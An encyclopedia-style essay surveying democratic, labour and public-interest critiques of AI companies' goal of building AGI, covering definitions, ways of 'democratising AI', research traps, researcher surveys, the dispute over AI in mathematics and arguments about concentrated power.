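# Public-interest critiques of the goal of building artificial general intelligence

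## AGI as a company goal, and who objects to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build one or the other and that everyone will benefit. Critics writing from democratic, labour and public-interest standpoints object that a few firms chose this goal, that it serves narrow interests and that it crowds out better uses of AI. Here, a public-interest critique is an objection that a goal neglects the interests of the people it affects or gives them too little say.

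Neither term has a fixed meaning. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses roughly this definition of AGI but warns that definitions vary. An early definition, from 1997 writing on international security, described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2023 a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. "Superintelligence" has become even vaguer since September 2026, as the US administration has also used the word for all AI. The narrower meaning applies below.

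### What the companies say they are building

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

OpenAI has kept this mission. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), list three current goals for the company. One is to build an automated AI researcher, and they expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The others are to speed up economic growth and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The same plan rejects "entirely automating everything", which is slightly at odds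 with the charter. The two are compatible if machines can be better than people at most paid work while people still do much of it, but neither document explains what would keep people in that work.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Fortune that the founders set out in 2010 to be "the first company to build artificial general intelligence", mainly to solve scientific problems. The laboratory now describes itself more cautiously, writing of the transformation that AI "and ultimately artificial general intelligence" could bring. This wording presents AGI as where its work leads without quite calling it the goal.

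Meta and Microsoft prefer the term "superintelligence" to AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on "personal superintelligence". Osmonbekov (2026) describes its vision as domestic, with an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" that helps its owner sleep, train and bake. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*, Microsoft has set up a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced systems built to serve people. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, says that experts at companies like Meta and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, "quibble with the term" AGI, even though many researchers treat it as an explicit or implicit goal.

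The companies have not all declared the same goal, so an objection to one company's goal may not apply to another's. The worry that machines will replace workers applies directly to OpenAI's definition, which measures success against paid work, but much less directly to an assistant that helps with baking.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that differences of this kind are differences of value. It treats intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that, like health, both describes something and approves of it. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which behaviour is worth having. OpenAI's definition assumes that economically valuable work is what counts. Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, once proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. The Apple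 co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should walk into an average American home and make coffee. Laboratories aiming at these two tests would hire different people and build different machines.

The Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI begins by treating a definition as a measurement tool, a common language for comparing models and tracking progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the paper soon makes value judgments: it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, and it argues that tests should reflect what people value beyond money. They don't consider these choices mistakes, but they object to people presenting political choices as technical ones. They also argue that if large corporations alone promote a vision of AGI, power will determine whose values prevail. Their argument is about who should choose, and it leaves open whether AGI, on some definition,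 would be a good choice.

### Four objections that people run together

People who are uneasy about AGI tend to voice several complaints at once, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The objection to speed is the easiest to separate from the others, because a person can want AGI and still think the companies are moving too fast. OpenAI acknowledged this concern early. In its charter, it warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Altman and Pachocki now want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

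Danger is a separate objection, because even a slow project can end badly. The companies concede much of it too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Constantin also notes that the post does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

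Another question is who will end up with the money and the power. Zuckerberg calls concentration the biggest AI risk in an essay (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), and he proposes distributing the technology broadly (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a few companies control superintelligence.

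Even if the companies kept every one of these promises, and AGI arrived slowly, stayed under control and cost almost nothing to use, a critic could still ask why AI research should try to match the human mind in general rather than solve particular problems, and who was entitled to choose that goal. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix that she had once worked on assistive technology, where the goal is to help people, not to build AGI. She thinks enthusiasm for AGI pushes such work aside. Eryk Salvaggio, who teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology, worried in the same interview about systems that "do not allow for political participation in goal setting".

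The companies concede the least on this point. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same post where it proposes limits on superintelligence.

This discussion focuses on two main objections, one to the goal itself and the other about gains and power. It covers speed and danger only where they affect who decides. The two objections are hard to separate in practice, because a machine that outperforms people at most paid work would change who earns an income and who can bargain for a better one. A critic who starts by questioning how the gains are divided can therefore end up doubting the goal.

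### Two meanings of the public interest

The public interest can mean what benefits people, such as better health, higher incomes and more free time. It can also mean what people would decide under fair procedures, in which everyone affected has good information and an equal say. The two often agree, since people know a fair amount about what is good for them, but they can conflict.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, point out that wide access to tools such as a model that gives medical advice could help people who struggle to reach a doctor because of cost or distance. They also raise the possibility that the public would rather restrict access to certain AI systems. In a hypothetical case, a medical model would save lives on balance, but a well-run citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, hears all the evidence and votes to keep it out of general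 use because its members want a human being to answer for medical mistakes. Releasing the model would serve the public interest by saving lives, but override the public interest as the assembly judged it. More evidence need not resolve the conflict, since the members may accept every figure about lives saved and still care more about having someone to hold responsible.

Much of the dispute over AGI is between companies that promise it will benefit all of humanity and critics who object that nobody asked the public. That objection is about procedure, so a list of cured diseases does not answer it. Democratic authorisation means that the affected public, through institutions it controls, makes or approves the decision to pursue a goal. A fair vote for AGI would supply that authorisation, but it would not guarantee that AGI turned out well for anybody.

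Both senses are open to abuse. Somebody has to say what counts as a benefit, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people disagree about exactly this. What the public "would decide" is guesswork until someone holds the assembly or the vote, and meanwhile any company or campaign group can claim to know the answer.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

Companies often say they are democratising AI. They usually don't mean that the public will make decisions, although the phrase suggests it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four ways people use the phrase.

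The most common meaning of "democratising AI" is the democratisation of use, or making AI easy for many people to access. Microsoft meant this when it spoke of putting intelligence into every application. Wide use is not always desirable. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery tool, which would greatly help a fairly small group, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, but which a malicious user could use to find new toxins.

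Democratising AI development means helping more people build AI by sharing models, computing power or training. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, over about a year. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it.

Democratising benefits, which Seger and colleagues also discuss in terms of profits, means spreading the wealth that goes to the firms that control advanced AI. A government could do this through taxes and a basic income. The firms could also voluntarily commit in advance, through a "Windfall Clause", to give away a meaningful portion of their profits in any year when those profits pass a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.

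Finally, democratising governance means giving the people affected by AI some influence over whether, how and by whom it is built and used, for instance through referendums, citizens' assemblies and public hearings. Seger and colleagues argue that this takes priority over the other kinds of democratisation, because wider use or development is desirable only if the people affected want it. If the public had real control, it might well vote for less access.

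Under this classification, the promised personal AGI for everyone on Earth would democratise use, and the "meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" that Altman and Pachocki want for everyone would democratise benefit. Neither would give recipients any control over what the company builds next.

OpenAI has also made promises about governance, and they have grown over time. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed a worldwide democratic say over the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, though the company admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism. The proposal covered how the systems would be set up, but not whether to build them. By April 2026 Altman was writing that "key decisions about AI" should be made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone. Taken literally, that includes the decision to pursue AGI, yet the same text treats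 the AGI mission as given. The November 2026 post comes closest to putting the goal in question. As Constantin reports, it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and a society could presumably answer "not at all". However, the post does not propose any body through which society could give that answer and enforce it.

### The critics, from 2024 to 2026

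The critique of AGI as a goal took shape over about two years. It began among researchers in 2024, when Blili-Hamelin and colleagues challenged the idea that defining AGI is a technical job. The same year, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal asked whether companies may pursue AGI without the public's approval. Early in 2025, Blili-Hamelin, Mitchell, Salvaggio and their co-authors urged AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north star", and described six traps they think the goal leads research into. Later that year the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked whose interests the pursuit of AGI serves. Unions have raised the effects on workers whose tasks AI might take over, and legislators have asked what the law should allow.

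In May 2026 the Catholic Church joined them with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a letter setting out a pope's teaching. Its subject, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, which links its argument to Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII defended private property, but he held that a wage can be unjust even when the worker has agreed to it, and that workers may organise. Both claims rest on the premise that people have a dignity that does not depend on what they produce, so the economy exists to serve them. Applied to AI, the premise means that any goal should be judged by whether it serves the person. This test defines the public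 interest as what benefits people, even if a majority votes against it. The companies could accept the premise. Altman and Pachocki reject systems that "replace human judgment about what matters". The dispute is over whether AGI, which OpenAI defines as outperforming people at paid work, can pass the test.

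## Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Even someone who accepts that a company may set its own research goals can ask whether AGI is a good one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, because it aggravates six problems that the paper calls traps. A north-star goal is a single aim that steers a whole field. The paper doesn't argue that AGI is impossible, and it declines to define it. Its sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies including Google and Hugging Face, and they presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

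To say that AGI "aggravates" these problems is a modest claim. If AI research would have the problems anyway, dropping AGI as a goal would help but would not solve them. It therefore matters how much of each trap is due to AGI and how much to vague goals of any kind.

### Traps that other goals set too

The *illusion of consensus* occurs when a shared term makes people think they share a goal. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), Salvaggio, who also co-wrote the AGI Society paper, describes how the meaning of AGI kept changing in a conversation between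 the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser. By the end, they were describing AGI as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio notes could also describe a calculator.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the same trap in debates about privacy and fairness. They think disagreeing over such words is healthy as long as people do it openly.

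Some critics argue that pursuing AGI with poorly defined concepts and loose experiments worsens existing weaknesses in AI research, which they call "supercharging bad science". For example, a 2022 paper, presented as a step towards AGI, described a model that could link particular objects to a wider visual scene. The paper treated this as evidence of "imagination" without asking whether it corresponds to what people do when they imagine. Such a claim is hard to refute because nobody has said what would count against it. Researchers can also find a pattern in their results and then present it as the hypothesis they set out to test, or treat a working product as proof of a theory about why it works. Salvaggio compares this to a bridge, which can carry its load without anyone concluding that it understands gravity. The main problem here is vagueness. Tests of "language understanding" have the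 same weakness even when nobody mentions AGI, and a laboratory with a precise definition of AGI could run excellent experiments.

A field can also adopt a goal that lacks the scientific, engineering or social merit to justify it, because of money, circumstances or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the *goal lottery*. They see it in OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and in the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). High scores bring researchers attention even when the scores poorly predict how a model performs in use. As a historical example, they cite the long neglect of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, while the AI industry invested in expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists).

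That example fits their argument poorly, because an expert system for diagnosing infections had the sort of specific purpose they recommend, and the industry's bet on such systems still failed. The goal lottery is a problem for any goal that people adopt for bad reasons, however precisely they state it.

### Traps that AGI deepens

*Presuming value-neutrality* means describing a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up how well an agent does across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. The formula mentions no human values, but the weighting is a decision about which successes count more, and a nurse or a farmer might choose differently. The measure is mathematically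 exact, so the problem isn't vagueness. Other goals hide values too, but because "intelligence" is a term of approval, the choices behind AGI are easier to overlook than those behind a program for scheduling buses.

Researchers incur *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's generality to postpone scientific, engineering or social decisions. The term comes from technical debt, which is work that programmers put off and that becomes harder to do later. Salvaggio gives the example of experts who accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will provide a solution to the climate crisis. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant for every environment has no specific conditions to test under. "Generality" also has at least eight meanings in the research literature, from handling many kinds of task to coping with data that a model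 did not see in training, and most papers that rely on the word don't specify which meaning they use.

This trap is more specific to AGI than the other traps are. A hospital may describe poorly what it wants from software that reads X-rays, but nobody will put off a decision about energy policy while waiting for that software.

The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is leaving affected communities and experts from other disciplines out of the choice of research goals. Salvaggio's example is that labour unions have contributed little to discussions of AGI, although most people involved agree that it is meant to transform labour. Narrow systems have the same fault. Image-recognition software with a limited job mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after people first reported it. AGI makes the exclusion broader, because a few people are planning a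 machine that is supposed to do nearly everyone's work. Cost adds to the exclusion, since few organisations can afford computing on the scale that current AGI projects use, and the companies that can afford it have an advantage in setting the field's goals.

The paper supports its case with examples and with other researchers' criticisms. It does not compare laboratories that pursue AGI with similar ones that don't, so how much pursuing AGI worsens each problem is a matter of judgement.

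### Three recommendations, and the case for a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state their goals much more specifically, so that outsiders can check whether a system does what its makers intended. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, which could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. And they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people the results will affect, and the workers who label training data. They accept that strong agreement on one aim may be crucial in some cases, such as a climate crisis, but they don't think a research field should assume that it needs such agreement.

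If the field does want one overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI, and the AGI companies already say they want it. The paper defends the goal by saying that researchers have well-established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. That is a fair answer for a single product with a known set of users. It is less helpful when a product is good for patients and bad for the people who used to look after them, and for such cases the paper turns to democratic debate about the common good.

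The critics also consider an opponent who accepts most of their criticism and concludes that AGI needs a better definition. "Levels of AGI," a Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, is the leading attempt at one. It classifies systems as narrow or general and grades their performance. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. On this scale, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a superhuman narrow system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging general one. The scheme resembles the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, and a regulator could link particular risks to each level.

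Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that Morris and colleagues make a false consensus less likely by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They also concede that stating which risks a standard addresses makes its values explicit. The critics say they "cannot rule out" a version of the AGI goal that avoids the traps they describe.

They still reject AGI as a goal for three reasons. People often want it because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term also has so much cultural weight that, however it is defined, people will project utopias and catastrophes onto it to justify claims for more power and resources. Finally, they think communities trying to reach AGI often lose sight of what people need.

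The objection about cultural weight is mostly about the term "AGI", and a laboratory could answer it by saying "advanced AI" and changing nothing else. The conflict with pluralism is more serious, because computing power used for one general system isn't available for anything else. Whether that is a loss depends on what the general system can eventually do.

### What researchers believed in early 2025

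In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its community as part of a report by 24 senior researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students (AAAI, 2025). Some 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the figures on AGI may rest on far fewer than 475 answers.

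According to the survey report, which Salvaggio quotes, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, and 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI".

Salvaggio takes the 77% as support for better-defined goals, but the wording makes it weaker evidence than it looks. Hardly anyone would vote for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher could consistently want AGI on condition that the balance was acceptable. TechSpot reports that 70% in the same survey opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. It also reports that 82% supported public ownership of any AGI that private companies develop, whereas The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes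 the same result as support for public control, which a state can have without ownership. Researchers may also have become warier since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though a different survey can't show that the same people changed their minds.

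The 76% figure reflects what researchers believed in early 2025, and it is now out of date. According to The Decoder, the study's researchers saw weaknesses in the AI of the time that included long-term planning, causal reasoning, continuous learning and memory of past episodes. GPT-6 Astra has since taken ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal, learn how things behave and plan its actions without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It is hard to call planning in an unfamiliar setting a basic limitation of such a system. The gap between the two scores suggests that a lack of memory had limited the model, and that engineers could supply much of what was missing without inventing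 a new kind of AI.

Another belief from the survey has held up no better. Of the participants who estimated how much symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes how the group he leads in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by understanding how people prove them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Gowers says the group had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's phrase for the way that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

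Critics cited the 76% figure in 2025 to show that AGI was a long way off, but it can no longer be used to show that. A defender of the figure could say that today's models rely on more than scale, or that they still fall short of AGI. Either could be true, since the quoted wording defines neither current approaches nor AGI.

### Which objections survive if AGI is near

Some critiques depend on AGI being distant or illusory. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, holds that even "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term began as marketing, a single name that John McCarthy and three colleagues needed for the varied problems they hoped to study at a summer project in 1956. In her view, the term still lumps together protein modelling, chess programs and translation software, and encourages people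 to imagine one machine that does it all. Her history may well be right, but language models that translate, write software and prove theorems look much more like that one machine than anything did when critics first made this argument.

The charge of hype has also weakened, at least in mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, advises policymakers "Don't believe the hype", because the industry has a commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. In September, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Peter Scholze signed it and, The Next Web reports, had earlier endorsed the Leiden Declaration. In the same month, 42 mathematicians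 who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that people keep asking whether the alarm about AI is just company hype, and that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves.

A company that announces AGI without defining the term is still engaging in hype, even if its model is remarkable.

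Salvaggio makes both kinds of argument. He opens with the survey to show that AGI isn't imminent, and he warns policymakers against depending on technical advances that may never come. Both points get weaker as the advances come. His complaint that unions have so little part in the discussion gets stronger. There would be time to bring them in if AGI were decades away, but if it is two years away, others will already have made most of the decisions. The argument about generality debt also gets stronger, since a society that has put off deciding what AI is for will have to decide in a hurry. The values that a laboratory builds into its idea of intelligence also matter more once a machine that embodies them is doing people's work.

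The claim that AGI crowds out better uses of AI is harder to assess, because pursuing AGI may prove worthwhile if a general system eventually does specific jobs as well as purpose-built tools would have. Mathematics is the best field for examining the claim, because general models have already had successes there and the people they were supposed to help have complained.

### Mathematics as the hard case

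On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, Fields medallists issued a declaration arguing that companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

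Until recently, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had understood something, because nobody could do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution without any person having had the idea. The medallists fear that companies will turn out true-or-false answers faster than people can absorb them. They also complain that rushed announcements leave out credit to earlier work, and they worry that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another if nobody does the slow work of explanation. They don't reject AI, which they say could speed up genuine understanding.

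This objection doesn't fit the six traps well. "Solve the Navier–Stokes problem" is a very specific goal, and a proof either works or doesn't. A laboratory could follow the advice to be specific and still pursue what mathematicians consider the wrong goal. Only the recommendation about inclusion would have helped, because mathematicians could have said what they wanted the solutions for.

According to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Terence Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. But by September he was describing companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

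Not all mathematicians agree that understanding comes first. Gowers declined to sign, although he thinks mathematics faces a crisis and shares many of the medallists' concerns. He describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding mainly to solve problems to people who solve problems mainly to understand. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. That weakens the claim that AI companies and "the mathematical community" have opposite goals, since part of the community has always been mainly interested in solving problems.

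In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. This is a good point against treating understanding as all or nothing. Nguyen's comparison with finding longitude at sea is weaker. That was once a celebrated scientific problem, and nobody minds that satellites now solve it for everyone. But sailors wanted to know where they were, and they can find that out from a satellite. If mathematicians want to know why something is true, they can't learn it from an answer they can't follow.

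In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan accepts that understanding matters more than results and asks why universities have never acted on this. Departments count papers and citations, and young researchers learn to "publish or perish" before their careers start. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being so good at producing it. On this view, AI companies have adopted a bad target that mathematicians set for themselves, and the declaration was a missed chance to change it.

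A stronger reply to those who want the field to drop AGI is that these abilities came from models built for general use. Gowers and his group worked directly on automatic theorem proving, with expert knowledge and a clear purpose, but companies' general-purpose models overtook them. Had the field spread its computing power over many specific projects, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, mathematicians might have waited much longer for the results they now have. The same could be true of unplanned benefits in other subjects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research in which diverse groups solve problems better, but that research didn't compare many small projects with one very large model.

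The reply supports general methods, but a company can use those without aiming to outperform people at most paid work. The benefit was also partly planned, since companies deliberately pursued famous problems once their models were strong enough. Researchers in the AAAI study cited AlphaFold as an example of what a specialised system can do for science, but it came from a laboratory whose founders had set out to build AGI, so both sides can fairly claim it. Settling the matter would require comparing specific and general projects that get the same money and computing power, and nobody has done that.

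### Capability and the institutions around it

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, while most work has no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested the most capable AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, but for now these first results are a reason to doubt that AI's success at proving theorems shows it can do most cognitive work.

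Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had taken a related position the year before in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and they think this will determine how quickly AI affects society.

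The three researchers place themselves between two camps. The first believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. It includes many AI chief executives and, the researchers say, some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down because they too think capability decides everything. The second camp treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants the technology to fit around them. The Fields medallists have something in common with the second camp because they defend the way mathematicians have long worked, but they also say their profession will have to adapt.

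Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle and ask what would make trials faster, such as testing drugs in computer simulations or reforming regulators. Those are specific goals of the kind that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and a company could build AGI without achieving either. A more capable model might still make both easier to achieve, so this position gives little support to people who want research on general systems to stop.

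## Whose interests the pursuit of AGI serves

In *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the pursuit of AGI mainly benefits the people who chose that goal. In the chapter *A Roadmap for Action*, they write that investment in AI is about "hoarding power for the few".

The charge that AGI serves narrow interests can mean that companies pursue it for private gain, that only a few people will benefit, or that only a few people make the decisions. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

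### The case of a vaccine maker

Suppose a company develops a vaccine purely to make money, and the vaccine protects millions of people from a dangerous disease. Despite the private motive, the benefits are broad and extend even to unvaccinated people, who are less likely to catch the disease from those who took the vaccine. Control may still be narrow if a handful of executives decide which disease to work on, what a dose costs and which countries get it first. A critic could object to that narrow control while accepting that nearly everyone is better off.

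Control can also determine who benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* says that companies used patents and secrecy laws to deny COVID-19 vaccines to countries in the Global South. The vaccines did enormous good, but if this account is right, a few firms had a large say in who waited for them.

Evidence about motive has to come from cases where profit and the stated mission conflict, because a company that can pursue both doesn't show which it values more. Contracts and share structures are useful here, since the people who write them must decide in advance which takes priority. Judging the gains would require adding up what users, workers, shareholders and bystanders win and lose, then comparing the result with what would have happened if the same money and computing power had gone to other uses. Nobody can observe that alternative, so claims about gains are the hardest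 to settle. Control is the easiest to document, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish who can vote and who appoints the board.

### AI Now's argument, step by step

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve nearly every problem, building it looks more urgent than working on any one of them. AI Now cites former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. *Consulting the Record* finds the same reasoning in lobbying documents. Google began its March 2025 recommendations to the Trump administration with AI's potential to "revolutionize healthcare", then asked for more energy for data centres and a federal override of state AI laws. That month, Anthropic cited its chief executive's prediction about ending cancer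 when it recommended more energy infrastructure and faster adoption of AI by government.

These documents show companies using a promise about disease to ask for electricity and favourable policy, but not that the promise persuaded anyone. AI Now infers that AGI has gained priority over other public goals, but part of its evidence is only Ezra Klein's remark to Ben Buchanan about a sense that government would need rebuilding for the age of AGI.

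The next step in the argument is that the promise of AGI justifies investment and public subsidy. *Too Big to Fail*, another chapter of AI Now's report, documents a good deal of public support. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy said it had identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data-centre construction, and a presidential order that month cited demand from AI data centres as a reason to mine more coal. AI Now compares this support to an industry bailout. Seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a collapse in AI spending would hurt many people with savings in shares. In June 2026 the Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* described a similar sense in Washington that AI is "too strategic to fail". *The Big AI State*, published the same month by the research organisation Data & Society, asks how the United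 States could use this power for "an egalitarian, worker-driven agenda for innovation", which suggests that it objects to the purpose of the support rather than to state support itself.

It is unclear how much of the support depends on AGI. Data centres that run today's products need electricity whether or not their owners hope to build AGI, and rivalry with China gives officials another reason to help. AI Now's own historical comparison strengthens this doubt. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances in AI that failed to meet its own goals. Hopes for military uses and anxiety about Japan drove the programme, before the term AGI was popular. If governments will overspend on AI without a promise of AGI, removing that promise may not save them much money.

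AI Now also uses a weak example. It cites Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with the investment company SoftBank, as a case of a company committing even more to scale after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched leading American models with far less computing power. OpenAI announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, six days before DeepSeek's model caused technology shares to fall sharply, so the project can hardly have been a response to that shock.

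The AI Now Institute argues that the pursuit of AGI rewards firms that already hold computing power. Around 2012 it became clear that researchers could greatly improve models by applying more data and computing power to existing methods. The institute says this "bigger-is-better" approach "lines up neatly" with the incentives of companies that own the data centres. Their advantage is well documented, but the fact that scale suited these companies doesn't show that they chose it for that reason, since scale also worked. The theorem-proving group led by Timothy Gowers had no commercial interest in data centres, and it also saw general models overtake its own methods.

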